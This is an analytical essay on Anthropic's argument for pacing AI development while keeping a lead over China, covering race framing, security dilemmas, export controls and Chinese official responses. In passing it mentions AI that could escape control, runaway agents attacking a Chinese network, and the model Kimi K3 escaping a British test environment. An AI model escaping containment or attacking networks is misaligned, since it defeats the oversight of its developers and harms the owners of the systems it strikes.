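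This is a good argument that extra time has become more valuable, but it does not show how much time is needed. Gan models how much a single lab would need if it had to keep its monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and, because of a rival, could finish no more than 12 months late. In his scenario, safety research has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger nearly six times. If the lab gave all its compute to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and all of them about 17 months. The lab has 30 months, which is the 18 it would take at full speed plus the 12 of allowed delay. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, the lab could not meet both limits even by spending all 30 months on safety.

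Nobody has measured that productivity, so nobody knows whether Amodei or Lifland is closer to the truth. But judging by Gan's models, how the time is used matters as much as how long it lasts. In this scenario, a lab that spends a year putting all its compute into safety research, then develops its models on the usual schedule, can cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than he assumes. In his model of racing labs, which devote only 5 percent of their compute to safety throughout, a common rule with the same 12-month limit still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. A lead would therefore be worth much more to a company that moved its chips and researchers to safety work than to one that just waited.

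Amodei wants to gain a year or two for safety, but he writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. They would have to use up a full 12-month lead to gain one year, and a shorter lead would not be enough. To gain two years under his limit, they would need the longest lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 and would have to use up all of that too. The prospects are better if China slows down when it has less to copy, or if American companies can regain their lead through superior compute. At least one of these must hold for Amodei's plan to gain the time he wants and still leave the United States with a lead for deterrence.

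Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has answered the worry about China well enough for now. The United States has other ways to hold China back, including three chip bills that Amodei supports, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This argument is a convincing defense of delays of weeks or months, but not of the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary.

Amodei also wrote in the November essay that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He attached no condition about China to that promise. If he came to agree with Lifland that safety would take far longer than any American lead, he would have to choose between the promise and his rule that democracies must not slow down by more than they are ahead.

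## Whether the framing feeds an international race

Amodei holds that democracies may slow AI development only by as much as their lead allows, so he treats the contest with China as a fact that American companies have to work around. Critics reply that people help create this contest when they describe AI development as a race between states that their own side must win or stay ahead in. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a longer study of the industry's use of this race framing, calls Amodei a key player in promoting it.

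The charge contains four claims about cause and effect:

1. Race talk makes China's leaders race harder.
2. It gives American politicians a reason to reject regulation.
3. It gives other companies an excuse to speed up.
4. It makes a pre-emptive attack more likely, by suggesting that a window is closing.

Any of these could be true of race talk in general without being true of Anthropic's, because many others talk this way and the company started fairly late.

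### The security dilemma

A country that arms only to defend itself can still frighten its rivals, who cannot see its intentions and have to judge by its weapons. They arm in turn, the first country takes this as proof that its fears were right, and both end up less safe. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. AI is prone to it because the same model can find software flaws for a defender to repair or for an attacker to exploit. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI also cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments can therefore reach quite different views of who is ahead.

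Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, were among the first to treat talk of an AI race as a danger in itself. They worried that the race narrative, like an actual race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, and they looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), make the point more strongly in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They argue that the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma, because each side sees the other's investment as aggression and then takes it as further evidence that the race is real.

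This is plausible, but actions drive a security dilemma at least as much as words do. The Chinese government can observe American chip controls, data centers and military contracts directly. Words matter mostly when they change how an action is interpreted. A chip ban looks more threatening if a prominent supporter of it has also written that the result could be an "eternal 1991", as Amodei did in 2024.

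### When words can change the outcome

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task, would be a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both sides, and each races only if it expects the other to. Many people assume instead that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman hold that both sides are better off with restraint because racing could lead to war or a loss of control, and even a successful project would give whoever ran it enough power to end democracy at home.

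Some invented payoffs for the United States show the difference:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 4 | 1 |
| The United States races | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that China holds back, American restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice when *p* is above 50 percent. If American leaders became convinced that a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe, and the 1 fell to −2 as a result, restraint would be the better choice only when *p* was above 80 percent.

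Race framing can do harm in two ways. It can make leaders think the other side is less likely to hold back, and it can make them demand more certainty before they hold back themselves. The second effect resembles the role of enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*. Chinese leaders who read American statements face the same calculation.

The result depends on the top-left number being the largest. Someone who thinks the United States could win safely might value racing alone at 5 instead of 3. Racing would then be better at every value of *p*, and no reassurance from Beijing would make any difference. So how much the language matters depends on how dangerous leaders think winning would be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Amodei's pacing essays make the trust dilemma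 more believable by stressing that AI could escape control, but his passages on China make it less so.

### China's leaders

ÓhÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, has argued since 2025 that the race is partly imaginary. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", he called the idea of a race toward decisive strategic advantage a fiction that could become self-fulfilling. In an essay for The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote that China did not appear to be racing toward AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. Its leaders had not made AGI a national target, and they wanted AI to spread through the economy and help China move beyond cheap exports.

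Transformer adds later evidence. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions "general artificial intelligence" only to say that the country will explore paths for developing it. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's chips, which a serious state project would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. As late as October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

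China's restraint may not be entirely voluntary. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that betting everything on compute would make no sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. Anthropic could fairly reply that China is not racing because export controls are working. It could add that a government can seek to lead in AI without using the word AGI, and that Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and semiconductors.

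This evidence also weakens the critics' case. If China was still not racing toward AGI in 2026, nine years of American race talk had not made it start. Critics can say that the effect is still to come, or that the talk has driven China to work harder on something else, such as its own chips. But the controls explain the work on chips better than anything people said about them. Phenomenal World (2025) judges that the restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tougher controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. If Anthropic's lobbying helped to tighten the controls, it bears some responsibility for that effect, but because of its policy rather than its language.

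American products probably spur Chinese developers more than American essays do. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Claude Mythos Preview may have had a similar effect. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who, reacting to what the model could do, said China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun".

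There is a little direct evidence that the race framing has done harm in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan's opening says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark, and it concerned a government document, but it is plausible that officials who want to go slower lose arguments at home when the other side announces that it intends to win.

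### American politicians

The second claim has far more evidence, because politicians and lobbyists make the argument in public. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting work such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried the claim that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to outrace it in innovation, not to burden developers with European-style rules. Secretary of War Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

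People who dislike regulation would presumably oppose it even without the argument about China, so the argument matters more if it persuades people who might otherwise accept some rules. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, has warned that a country that falls behind China in AI will fall behind everywhere, so the premise at least has a wide audience. Samm Sacks told Transformer it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

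An episode in May 2026 shows both the force of the argument and its limits. President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, and the White House had invited the leaders of Anthropic and four other companies. It canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying in. The draft would have required little, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Developers could have volunteered to give the government early access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days, so that it could find and repair weaknesses before public release. The draft explicitly ruled out any mandatory license.

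Trump said he canceled the signing because "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. David Sacks, an investor who had been the White House's AI czar, had called him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's fear that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies and let China take the lead. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump before he canceled. But Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source with a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation".

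Twelve days later, Trump issued a version of the order. Fortune (2026) reported that it let the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. The argument about China therefore delayed a mild measure and may have helped shorten the review.

The episode is also evidence against the theory that a lead over China makes caution easier, because Trump cited the American lead as his reason for not adding a safeguard.

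Anthropic had published its paper on 2028 only a week earlier. In it, the company called 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity for American AI" and praised people working to make sure that democracies were "winning in 2028". Neither account of the cancellation mentions the paper, though the timing is suggestive, and the people who spoke to Trump had little reason to borrow Anthropic's arguments. Sacks disagrees with the company about chips and prefers to have Chinese AI run on American hardware. Both sides believe America must beat China, but they support opposite policies on exports. Because that belief can support such different policies, it is also easy to use against safety rules, regardless of who introduced it.

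### Other companies

American AI companies would have reason to hurry even without China, because they compete with one another for customers, staff and investment. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that the race to AGI was between American companies, with "the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, similarly accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence.

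Companies have invoked a race with China mainly to ask for things that would help them develop AI faster. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan and used it to argue for more data centers and looser copyright rules. Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while seeking defense contracts, and won several. If the framing has sped up AI development, it has probably done so more by helping companies get money and permits and avoid regulation than by making people feel less guilty about moving fast.

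Arbel and Tokson suggest that the framing also gives labs a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. Amodei's competitors could have used that alibi in September 2026, when his essay calling for a slowdown also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, but they did not. According to the timeline in Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026), Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. on September 12. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed early that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction that evening.

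An endorsement is easy to give, and Mok notes that all these men had commercial and political interests in how they responded. Still, this is the opposite of what the third claim predicts. Zuckerberg fits the claim better, since in August he had written about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Anthropic has campaigned for years to slow geopolitical rivals, and Zuckerberg's phrase shows how readily a competitor can combine that goal with accelerating American innovation.

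### The closing window

The fourth claim is that racing could lead to war. Katzke and Futerman start from a belief that advocates of racing already hold, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. For that to be true, superintelligence would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. But then a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might decide that a limited cyber or conventional attack on data centers or chip factories was less dangerous than waiting.

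They think this conclusion could fail only if the rival did not understand how important superintelligence is, the project was secret, or the rival believed it could win the race itself. They dismiss secrecy as probably impossible at the scale required. Anthropic's campaign affects the other two conditions. When Anthropic writes that AI will alter the balance of power among nations, it tells Beijing why superintelligence would matter. And a lead of 12 to 24 months, if Anthropic got it, would give Chinese leaders less hope of winning. A close race may therefore pose less risk to peace, even though Anthropic considers it dangerous for safety.

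Anthropic's wording makes this worse. In the May paper, it wrote that there might not be long to "lock in" the lead, and described a "potentially once-in-a-generation opportunity". It was trying to hurry American policymakers, but a reader in Beijing could conclude that China has to act before the lead becomes permanent. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if they thought American companies were close to AGI.

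There are good reasons to doubt that a country would go to war to stop a rival's AI. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over another's apparently harmless computing. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Chinese planners seem to think of AI as like electricity or the steam engine, which nobody would start a war to prevent. The danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, or if a crisis over Taiwan had already begun.

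Katzke and Futerman also limit their argument to a deliberate race for superintelligence, which they distinguish from preserving a general technological advantage. Anthropic's current goal of a lead measured in months is closer to preserving such an advantage, though the company expects the lead to become "overwhelming".

An attack is the least likely of the four effects and would be by far the worst. Anthropic's own statements also contribute more directly to this risk than to the other three effects. Nobody can yet observe how superintelligence would affect a nuclear deterrent, so governments have to rely partly on the predictions of those trying to build it. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's 2024 call for military superiority as evidence that American plans threaten China and Russia. A Chinese official arguing for a strike could quote the same passage. Anthropic could stop writing about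 windows and locked-in leads without changing any of its requests on export controls.

### How Washington answered the slowdown proposal

Trump replied to Amodei's September essay within two days, telling reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also attacked what he called a "sick conspiracy" against AI and insisted that the United States keep its lead over China (CNA, 2026, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*). Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, wrote that European governments would not consider halting AI either and that Chinese state media were hostile. The proposal had support from the heads of America's leading AI companies but almost none from governments.

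Commentators expanded on Trump's argument. Leavy, who called the plan a gift to China, wrote that the way to win the AI race is either to publish the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or to reach superintelligence first. In his view, Amodei's plan threatens both, because outside inspectors and tests before release do not suit models that anyone can download and change. China already leads in open-weight models, and users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

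Amodei had given these critics their premise when he agreed in the essay with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger". He may have been deliberately appealing to the administration, since Bessent reportedly belonged to the faction that took the risks of frontier models seriously and wanted Trump to sign the order in May. But anyone who accepts the premise is one step from Trump's conclusion that slowing down helps China take the lead.

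Trump would almost certainly have given the same reply anyway. He had used nearly the same words in May against a voluntary program, when nobody was asking him to slow anything down. He had revoked President Biden's safety order on his first day in office, and his Action Plan had made winning the race official policy in 2025. He had also been in open conflict with Anthropic since February, so he was unlikely to borrow its arguments.

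Trump also gave reasons for refusing that had nothing to do with China, and he would have had them even if Anthropic had never mentioned it. In posts on his social network, he called AI risk a hoax and asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). He also said that the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*).

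Anthropic's warnings did make the reply harder to answer. Amodei could not say that a Chinese lead would be tolerable, so he had to argue that a limited slowdown would not produce one. That argument depends on how many months ahead the United States is, which nobody can measure well. It also depends on a distinction between losing some of a lead and losing all of it, which the claim "Whoever wins AI, wins" does not allow for.

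But leaving China out would not have helped him. Critics would have said he had forgotten about it, and he could not have offered export controls as a way to protect the lead. By September 2026, any American who proposed a slowdown had to say something about China, whether or not Anthropic had helped create that situation.

Later in September, after Trump's refusal, the White House reached the voluntary accord with Anthropic and five other companies. As in the spring, the administration dismissed the safety advocates and then accepted a mild measure. The fear of losing to China seems to limit how far American policy can go more than it prevents any policy.

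### The defense

Anthropic's defenders can begin with the dates, most of which come from Transformer's history:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | China adopts Made in China 2025, which includes support for its chip industry |
| 2017 | China's State Council sets the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030 |
| 2017 | Altman tells US officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" |
| 2018 | Zuckerberg uses competition from China to argue against regulation |
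| 2021 | Former OpenAI researchers found Anthropic |
| 2021 | A US national security commission on AI calls for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts China's access to advanced chips |
| October 2024 | Amodei proposes the entente |
| January 2025 | Scale AI's chief executive tells Trump in a newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War" |

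The Chinese government wanted to lead in AI, and the US government wanted to prevent that, before Anthropic had a public position on either goal. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* dates the shift in American thinking to 2021 and 2022, when officials who had worried about misuse of AI in general began to focus on China. Other companies have also used much cruder language than Anthropic. Alex Karp of Palantir, for example, has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do.

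A stronger defense is that most companies that invoke China want fewer rules, while Anthropic wants chip controls and also asks for safety testing. If it had kept quiet, opponents of regulation would have gone on talking about China, and lawmakers would have heard less from people who think the United States can compete and still regulate. And if a Chinese lead is as dangerous as Anthropic believes, the company has a duty to say so. Some people will misuse a true warning, but that is rarely enough reason to withhold it.

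Many people who favor racing also think China would race whatever the United States did, a view that *Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes as common. In the payoffs above, that would mean *p* is close to zero. The 2017 plan gives this view some support, but its goal of leading in AI by 2030 is not a plan to build superintelligence, and the evidence about Chinese priorities is against the view.

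Anthropic's objection to the image of a race with a finish line also counts in its favor, though its own wording is less consistent. In the next part of the same May paper, it called the race for AI leadership "in large part a race for compute".

The objection is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a race with a finish line at least ends, and the winner can then relax. Arbel and Tokson agree that there is no finish line, and conclude that a lead in AI is worth having but is the same kind of advantage as a lead in any other industry. Governments could then weigh it against safety in the ordinary way. Anthropic concludes that democracies have to keep a large lead for as long as the contest lasts. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* complained that Amodei's DeepSeek essay similarly narrowed the options, offering readers a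 choice between American and Chinese domination and leaving out the possibility of not turning AI into a weapon.

The dates show that Anthropic did not start the contest, but it may still have added to it, and the company and the government are less separate than the table suggests. Transformer cites WIRED as reporting that the work behind the 2022 controls goes back to a small group that included Tarun Chhabra, who now runs national security policy at Anthropic. Amodei credited the entente to a draft from RAND, a research organization. RAND had funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. The foundation, under its new name, is also Transformer's main funder. Anthropic seems to have taken up ideas that were already circulating among people it knew and given them a larger audience.

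### Telling Anthropic's influence from the general climate

Anthropic's critics could reasonably argue that its warnings are unusually persuasive. Listeners discount a defense contractor's warnings about China because they know it has a financial interest, but they may believe a company that also asks for regulation and admits that its own product is dangerous. If so, Anthropic may have done more to spread the framing than one would expect from a company that adopted it late.

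An experiment could test this. Researchers could randomly assign voters or congressional staff to three groups and show them all the same safety bill. One group would also read a warning about China from Anthropic, another would read the same warning under Palantir's name, and the third would read no warning. Comparing the third group with the other two would measure the effect of race framing, and comparing the first two would measure what Anthropic's name adds. The published case against race framing relies instead on history, theory and quotations. Transformer's history is the most detailed, and it establishes who used the argument, when, and what they wanted, but it cannot show what politicians would have done if no one had made the argument.

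Documents could also provide evidence of influence. If a phrase that Anthropic coined appeared in a bill, or in the notes of an official who drafted the chip rules, it would at least show that somebody had read the company's work. Changes over time are harder to interpret because they can have several causes. China's main AI strategy did not mention AGI, while the 2026 Five-Year Plan mentioned it cautiously. By then Amodei had published two essays on competition with China, but DeepSeek had also become famous, and American companies had released several generations of better models.

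Amodei's change of position provides a rough test of whether Anthropic's framing influences governments. In May 2026, Anthropic urged the United States to break away from China, and in September Amodei urged the industry to slow down. Trump responded in much the same way both times, which suggests that he was not taking his cue from Anthropic. Nobody can make a similar comparison for Beijing, because the people whose reaction matters most do not explain their decisions to outsiders.

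## Whether pressure on China can go with cooperation

The Chinese government has at least answered Amodei in public, because his plan needs the government's help. Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips and also wants the American and Chinese governments to reach agreements on AI safety. Under export controls, American companies can spend only as much time on safety as their lead over China allows. Agreements could remove that limit if Chinese developers slowed down too.

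### The case for negotiating from ahead

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that the prospects for productive engagement with China "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It called a lead a prerequisite for favorable terms from authoritarian states. In its better scenario for 2028, the United States gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance, trade and strategic competition. For the present, Anthropic endorsed a more modest form of engagement, dialogue with Chinese AI experts "when possible".

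Anthropic does not explain in the paper why a lead would help, but there are reasonable arguments that it would. A country that expects to lose a contest has more to gain from ending it. The leader can also accept more risk in a deal, because if the other side cheats, the leader has some months to notice and respond before falling behind. But a country that is far ahead needs a deal less, and one that is far behind may refuse terms that would keep it there.

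The history of nuclear arms control gives some support to both sides. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international authority controlled nuclear technology everywhere. The Soviet Union would have had to abandon its own bomb program first. It refused, and tested a bomb in 1949. In 1963 the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, yet the two countries signed a treaty against testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Both could still test underground, so the treaty did not commit the Soviet Union to staying behind. They first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers.

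Anthropic's approach also has a timing problem. It hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that his proposed restrictions could widen the lead significantly "over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). But he feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If talks go best from a lead that takes years to build, some of the dangers they should prevent could arrive first.

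This objection is weaker if AI develops more slowly than Amodei expects. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions seven assumptions, the first of which is that transformative AI will arrive within two years. With more time, the United States could build a lead first and negotiate later. But Anthropic would then have less reason to press policymakers to lock in a lead now.

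### The third step of Amodei's plan

The first two steps of the September plan concern outside evaluators and coordination among companies in democracies. In the third, Amodei asked democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. He expected some steps to be much harder than others but wrote that they need not happen strictly in order. Washington could therefore start talking to Beijing before American companies had agreed on any limits of their own.

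By November, Amodei had added a condition to the third step, describing it as pursuing coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The September essay had also called for the controls, but its summary of the third step did not mention them. A negotiator who followed the November wording could not offer to relax the controls.

Amodei told CBS News that the United States and China could probably agree on a treaty banning the use of AI to make biological weapons, and added that "even the Chinese don't want that". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objected to the word "even" and to the founder of a technology company making diplomatic recommendations for the United States.

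Chip controls would hardly get in the way of such a treaty, since both governments would be giving up something neither wants. The treaty would be worth having, but it would not slow the development of AI.

### The condition for a pause

In the November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Six days later, on December 6, he posted on X that "we should do it" if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). He thought such a pause was very unlikely to happen and even less likely to last long, but wrote that "we should try". He opposed a pause by the American industry alone, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

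The two statements are hard to reconcile. In November he gave three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. A global pause would remove only the first reason, and it would still delay the benefits. Perhaps he had changed his mind about whether the delay was worth it, or perhaps in November he was considering only realistic pauses.

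Amodei believes that a global pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two, about as much time as he had hoped to gain by pacing. A pause that included China would not use up any of the American lead, so it would avoid the main difficulty in his plan, which is that a lead of 6 to 12 months cannot cover a two-year delay.

Amodei can easily offer this condition as long as he expects China to refuse. It also gives Beijing a veto, because the American industry would continue if the danger became obvious to American researchers while Chinese leaders still doubted it. The post concerned the industry as a whole, and he had promised in November that "we would stop" if he came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Anthropic can keep both positions only if it is willing to stop alone while others continue, which goes further than the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

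Amodei thought it more realistic that democracies would adopt security measures and export controls that hold China back, while China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party. The result would be a global slowdown without a treaty. This is a good answer to the charge that he wants China to cooperate in its own containment, because China's leaders would restrain AI for their own reasons. But nobody would verify China's restraint, so American companies would have to guess how much a secretive rival had slowed.

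### How Beijing responded

China's foreign ministry replied to the September essay two days after Amodei published it. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a ministry spokesman, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The ministry added that all parties should work together on AI. A harsher editorial in Global Times, a state newspaper, treated the talk of safety as cover for a "Cold War playbook" against China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

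Stan reported a second official reaction, in which the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" in AI. That report is probably mistaken, because the ministry had used almost the same words about American accusations of distillation on September 9, three days before the essay appeared, according to People's Daily's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Without the second reaction, the official response in September was one answer at a press conference, which is weak evidence that China had rejected a slowdown.

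Global Times also interviewed three scholars, whose comments People's Daily reprinted. Xiang Ligang, who follows telecoms and technology policy, called Amodei's argument contradictory. Xiang said Amodei admits that pacing AI will eventually require cooperation with China but also wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and access to models, with the stated aim of widening the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic from Chinese open-source competitors.

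Liu Shaoshan, a Shenzhen researcher who once worked with Amodei, said describing AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its valuation. But he warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

A state newspaper chose these scholars and their quotations, but outsiders describe the Chinese view similarly. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that Beijing finds it ironic that Washington asks for cooperation while limiting the compute needed for it, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

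Xiang is right that the two aims are in tension, but governments often pursue both. For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc through a joint committee called CoCom, and they still signed arms treaties with Moscow. Doing both is harder when the agreement covers the same technology as the restrictions. Under a pacing agreement both countries would slow down, whereas Amodei wants the controls to slow China so that the United States gets further ahead. A Chinese negotiator would reasonably ask whether the agreement was another way to widen the American lead.

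Pressure on China has not prevented cooperation on smaller agreements such as the AI hotline. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the White House took steps to establish a line for reporting AI incidents to China and receiving such reports. The chip controls were in force at the time, and American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation earlier that month. Amodei applauded the hotline in a footnote to the November essay.

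The hotline could be valuable if runaway agents like OpenAI's attacked a Chinese network and Beijing had to decide whether the US government had sent them. But neither country gives up any capability by agreeing to report accidents, so the hotline is weak evidence about whether China would accept limits on its AI development while the controls remained.

Distrust of Anthropic extends to the Chinese researchers it would like to talk with. The day after Amodei's essay, Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek wrote a blog post, which *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates in part. Liu wanted everyone to have cheap and open access to the most advanced AI. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it, and he especially did not want Anthropic to control it.

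Liu expected AI to match him at his job within a year. He kept working on AI because other companies would build the same thing if he stopped. Amodei makes much the same argument about China.

Amodei's language could also reduce Western support for cooperation. A freelance policy adviser argued this in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026). The adviser cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but conceded that it did not cover political leaders, who would decide whether to cooperate.

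### Signs of concern in China

Shultz complained that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China do not care about losing control of AI. Chinese officials do at least talk about the risks of AI. In September the head of the Ministry of State Security called for China to speed up work on a system for managing "AI security risks", according to Castillo and Chan.

However, he may not have meant loss of control. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and a security chief may worry most about the party's opponents using AI. His ministry could counter that threat through censorship and surveillance without slowing AI research, so his concern is weak evidence for Amodei's hope that China will limit its own development.

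By December the foreign ministry had become more conciliatory. When asked about Amodei's post on a global pause, spokeswoman Mao Ning said governments must promptly improve measures to prevent AI "from getting out of control", The News International reported. She neither accepted nor rejected a pause.

Mao called for a global framework based on broad consensus, and her ministry spoke of "genuine multilateralism". Beijing probably wants the rules to come from a forum where every country has a say. Amodei instead proposes a coalition of democracies that would set standards first and then admit countries that meet them.

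The change of tone fits a prediction by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), he judged that Beijing had rejected a slowdown partly because it fiercely opposed American efforts to contain China's economy, and that its position might change as Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. If he is right, incidents like Kimi K3's escape from a British test environment may do more to encourage cooperation than anything Anthropic writes.

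### Three bargaining positions

People who want a deal with China disagree about what the United States should do first. Anthropic would extend the American lead and negotiate from there. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the view that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States should offer a mutual deal and be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to get it. The threat would also commit Washington to hold off if China agreed.

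The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research before the talks begin. Lifland writes that a pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. He thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary, because he expects making AI safe to take longer than any American lead would allow. He criticizes Amodei for mentioning international coordination so little that a domestic slowdown seems sufficient.

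A small calculation with invented numbers shows how each approach might affect China's decision. Suppose China values winning the race at 1, coming second at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. If it refuses a deal, it has a chance *q* of overtaking the United States, and the race ends in disaster with probability *r*. Refusing is then worth

(1 − *r*) × (*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*)).

A deal that prevents disaster but freezes the present order is worth 0.5. If *q* is 50 percent, China does better by signing only if it thinks the risk of disaster is above 33 percent. If export controls cut *q* to 10 percent, the risk only has to be above 9 percent. This is the best argument for Anthropic's approach, since a country with little hope of winning has less to lose by agreeing to stop.

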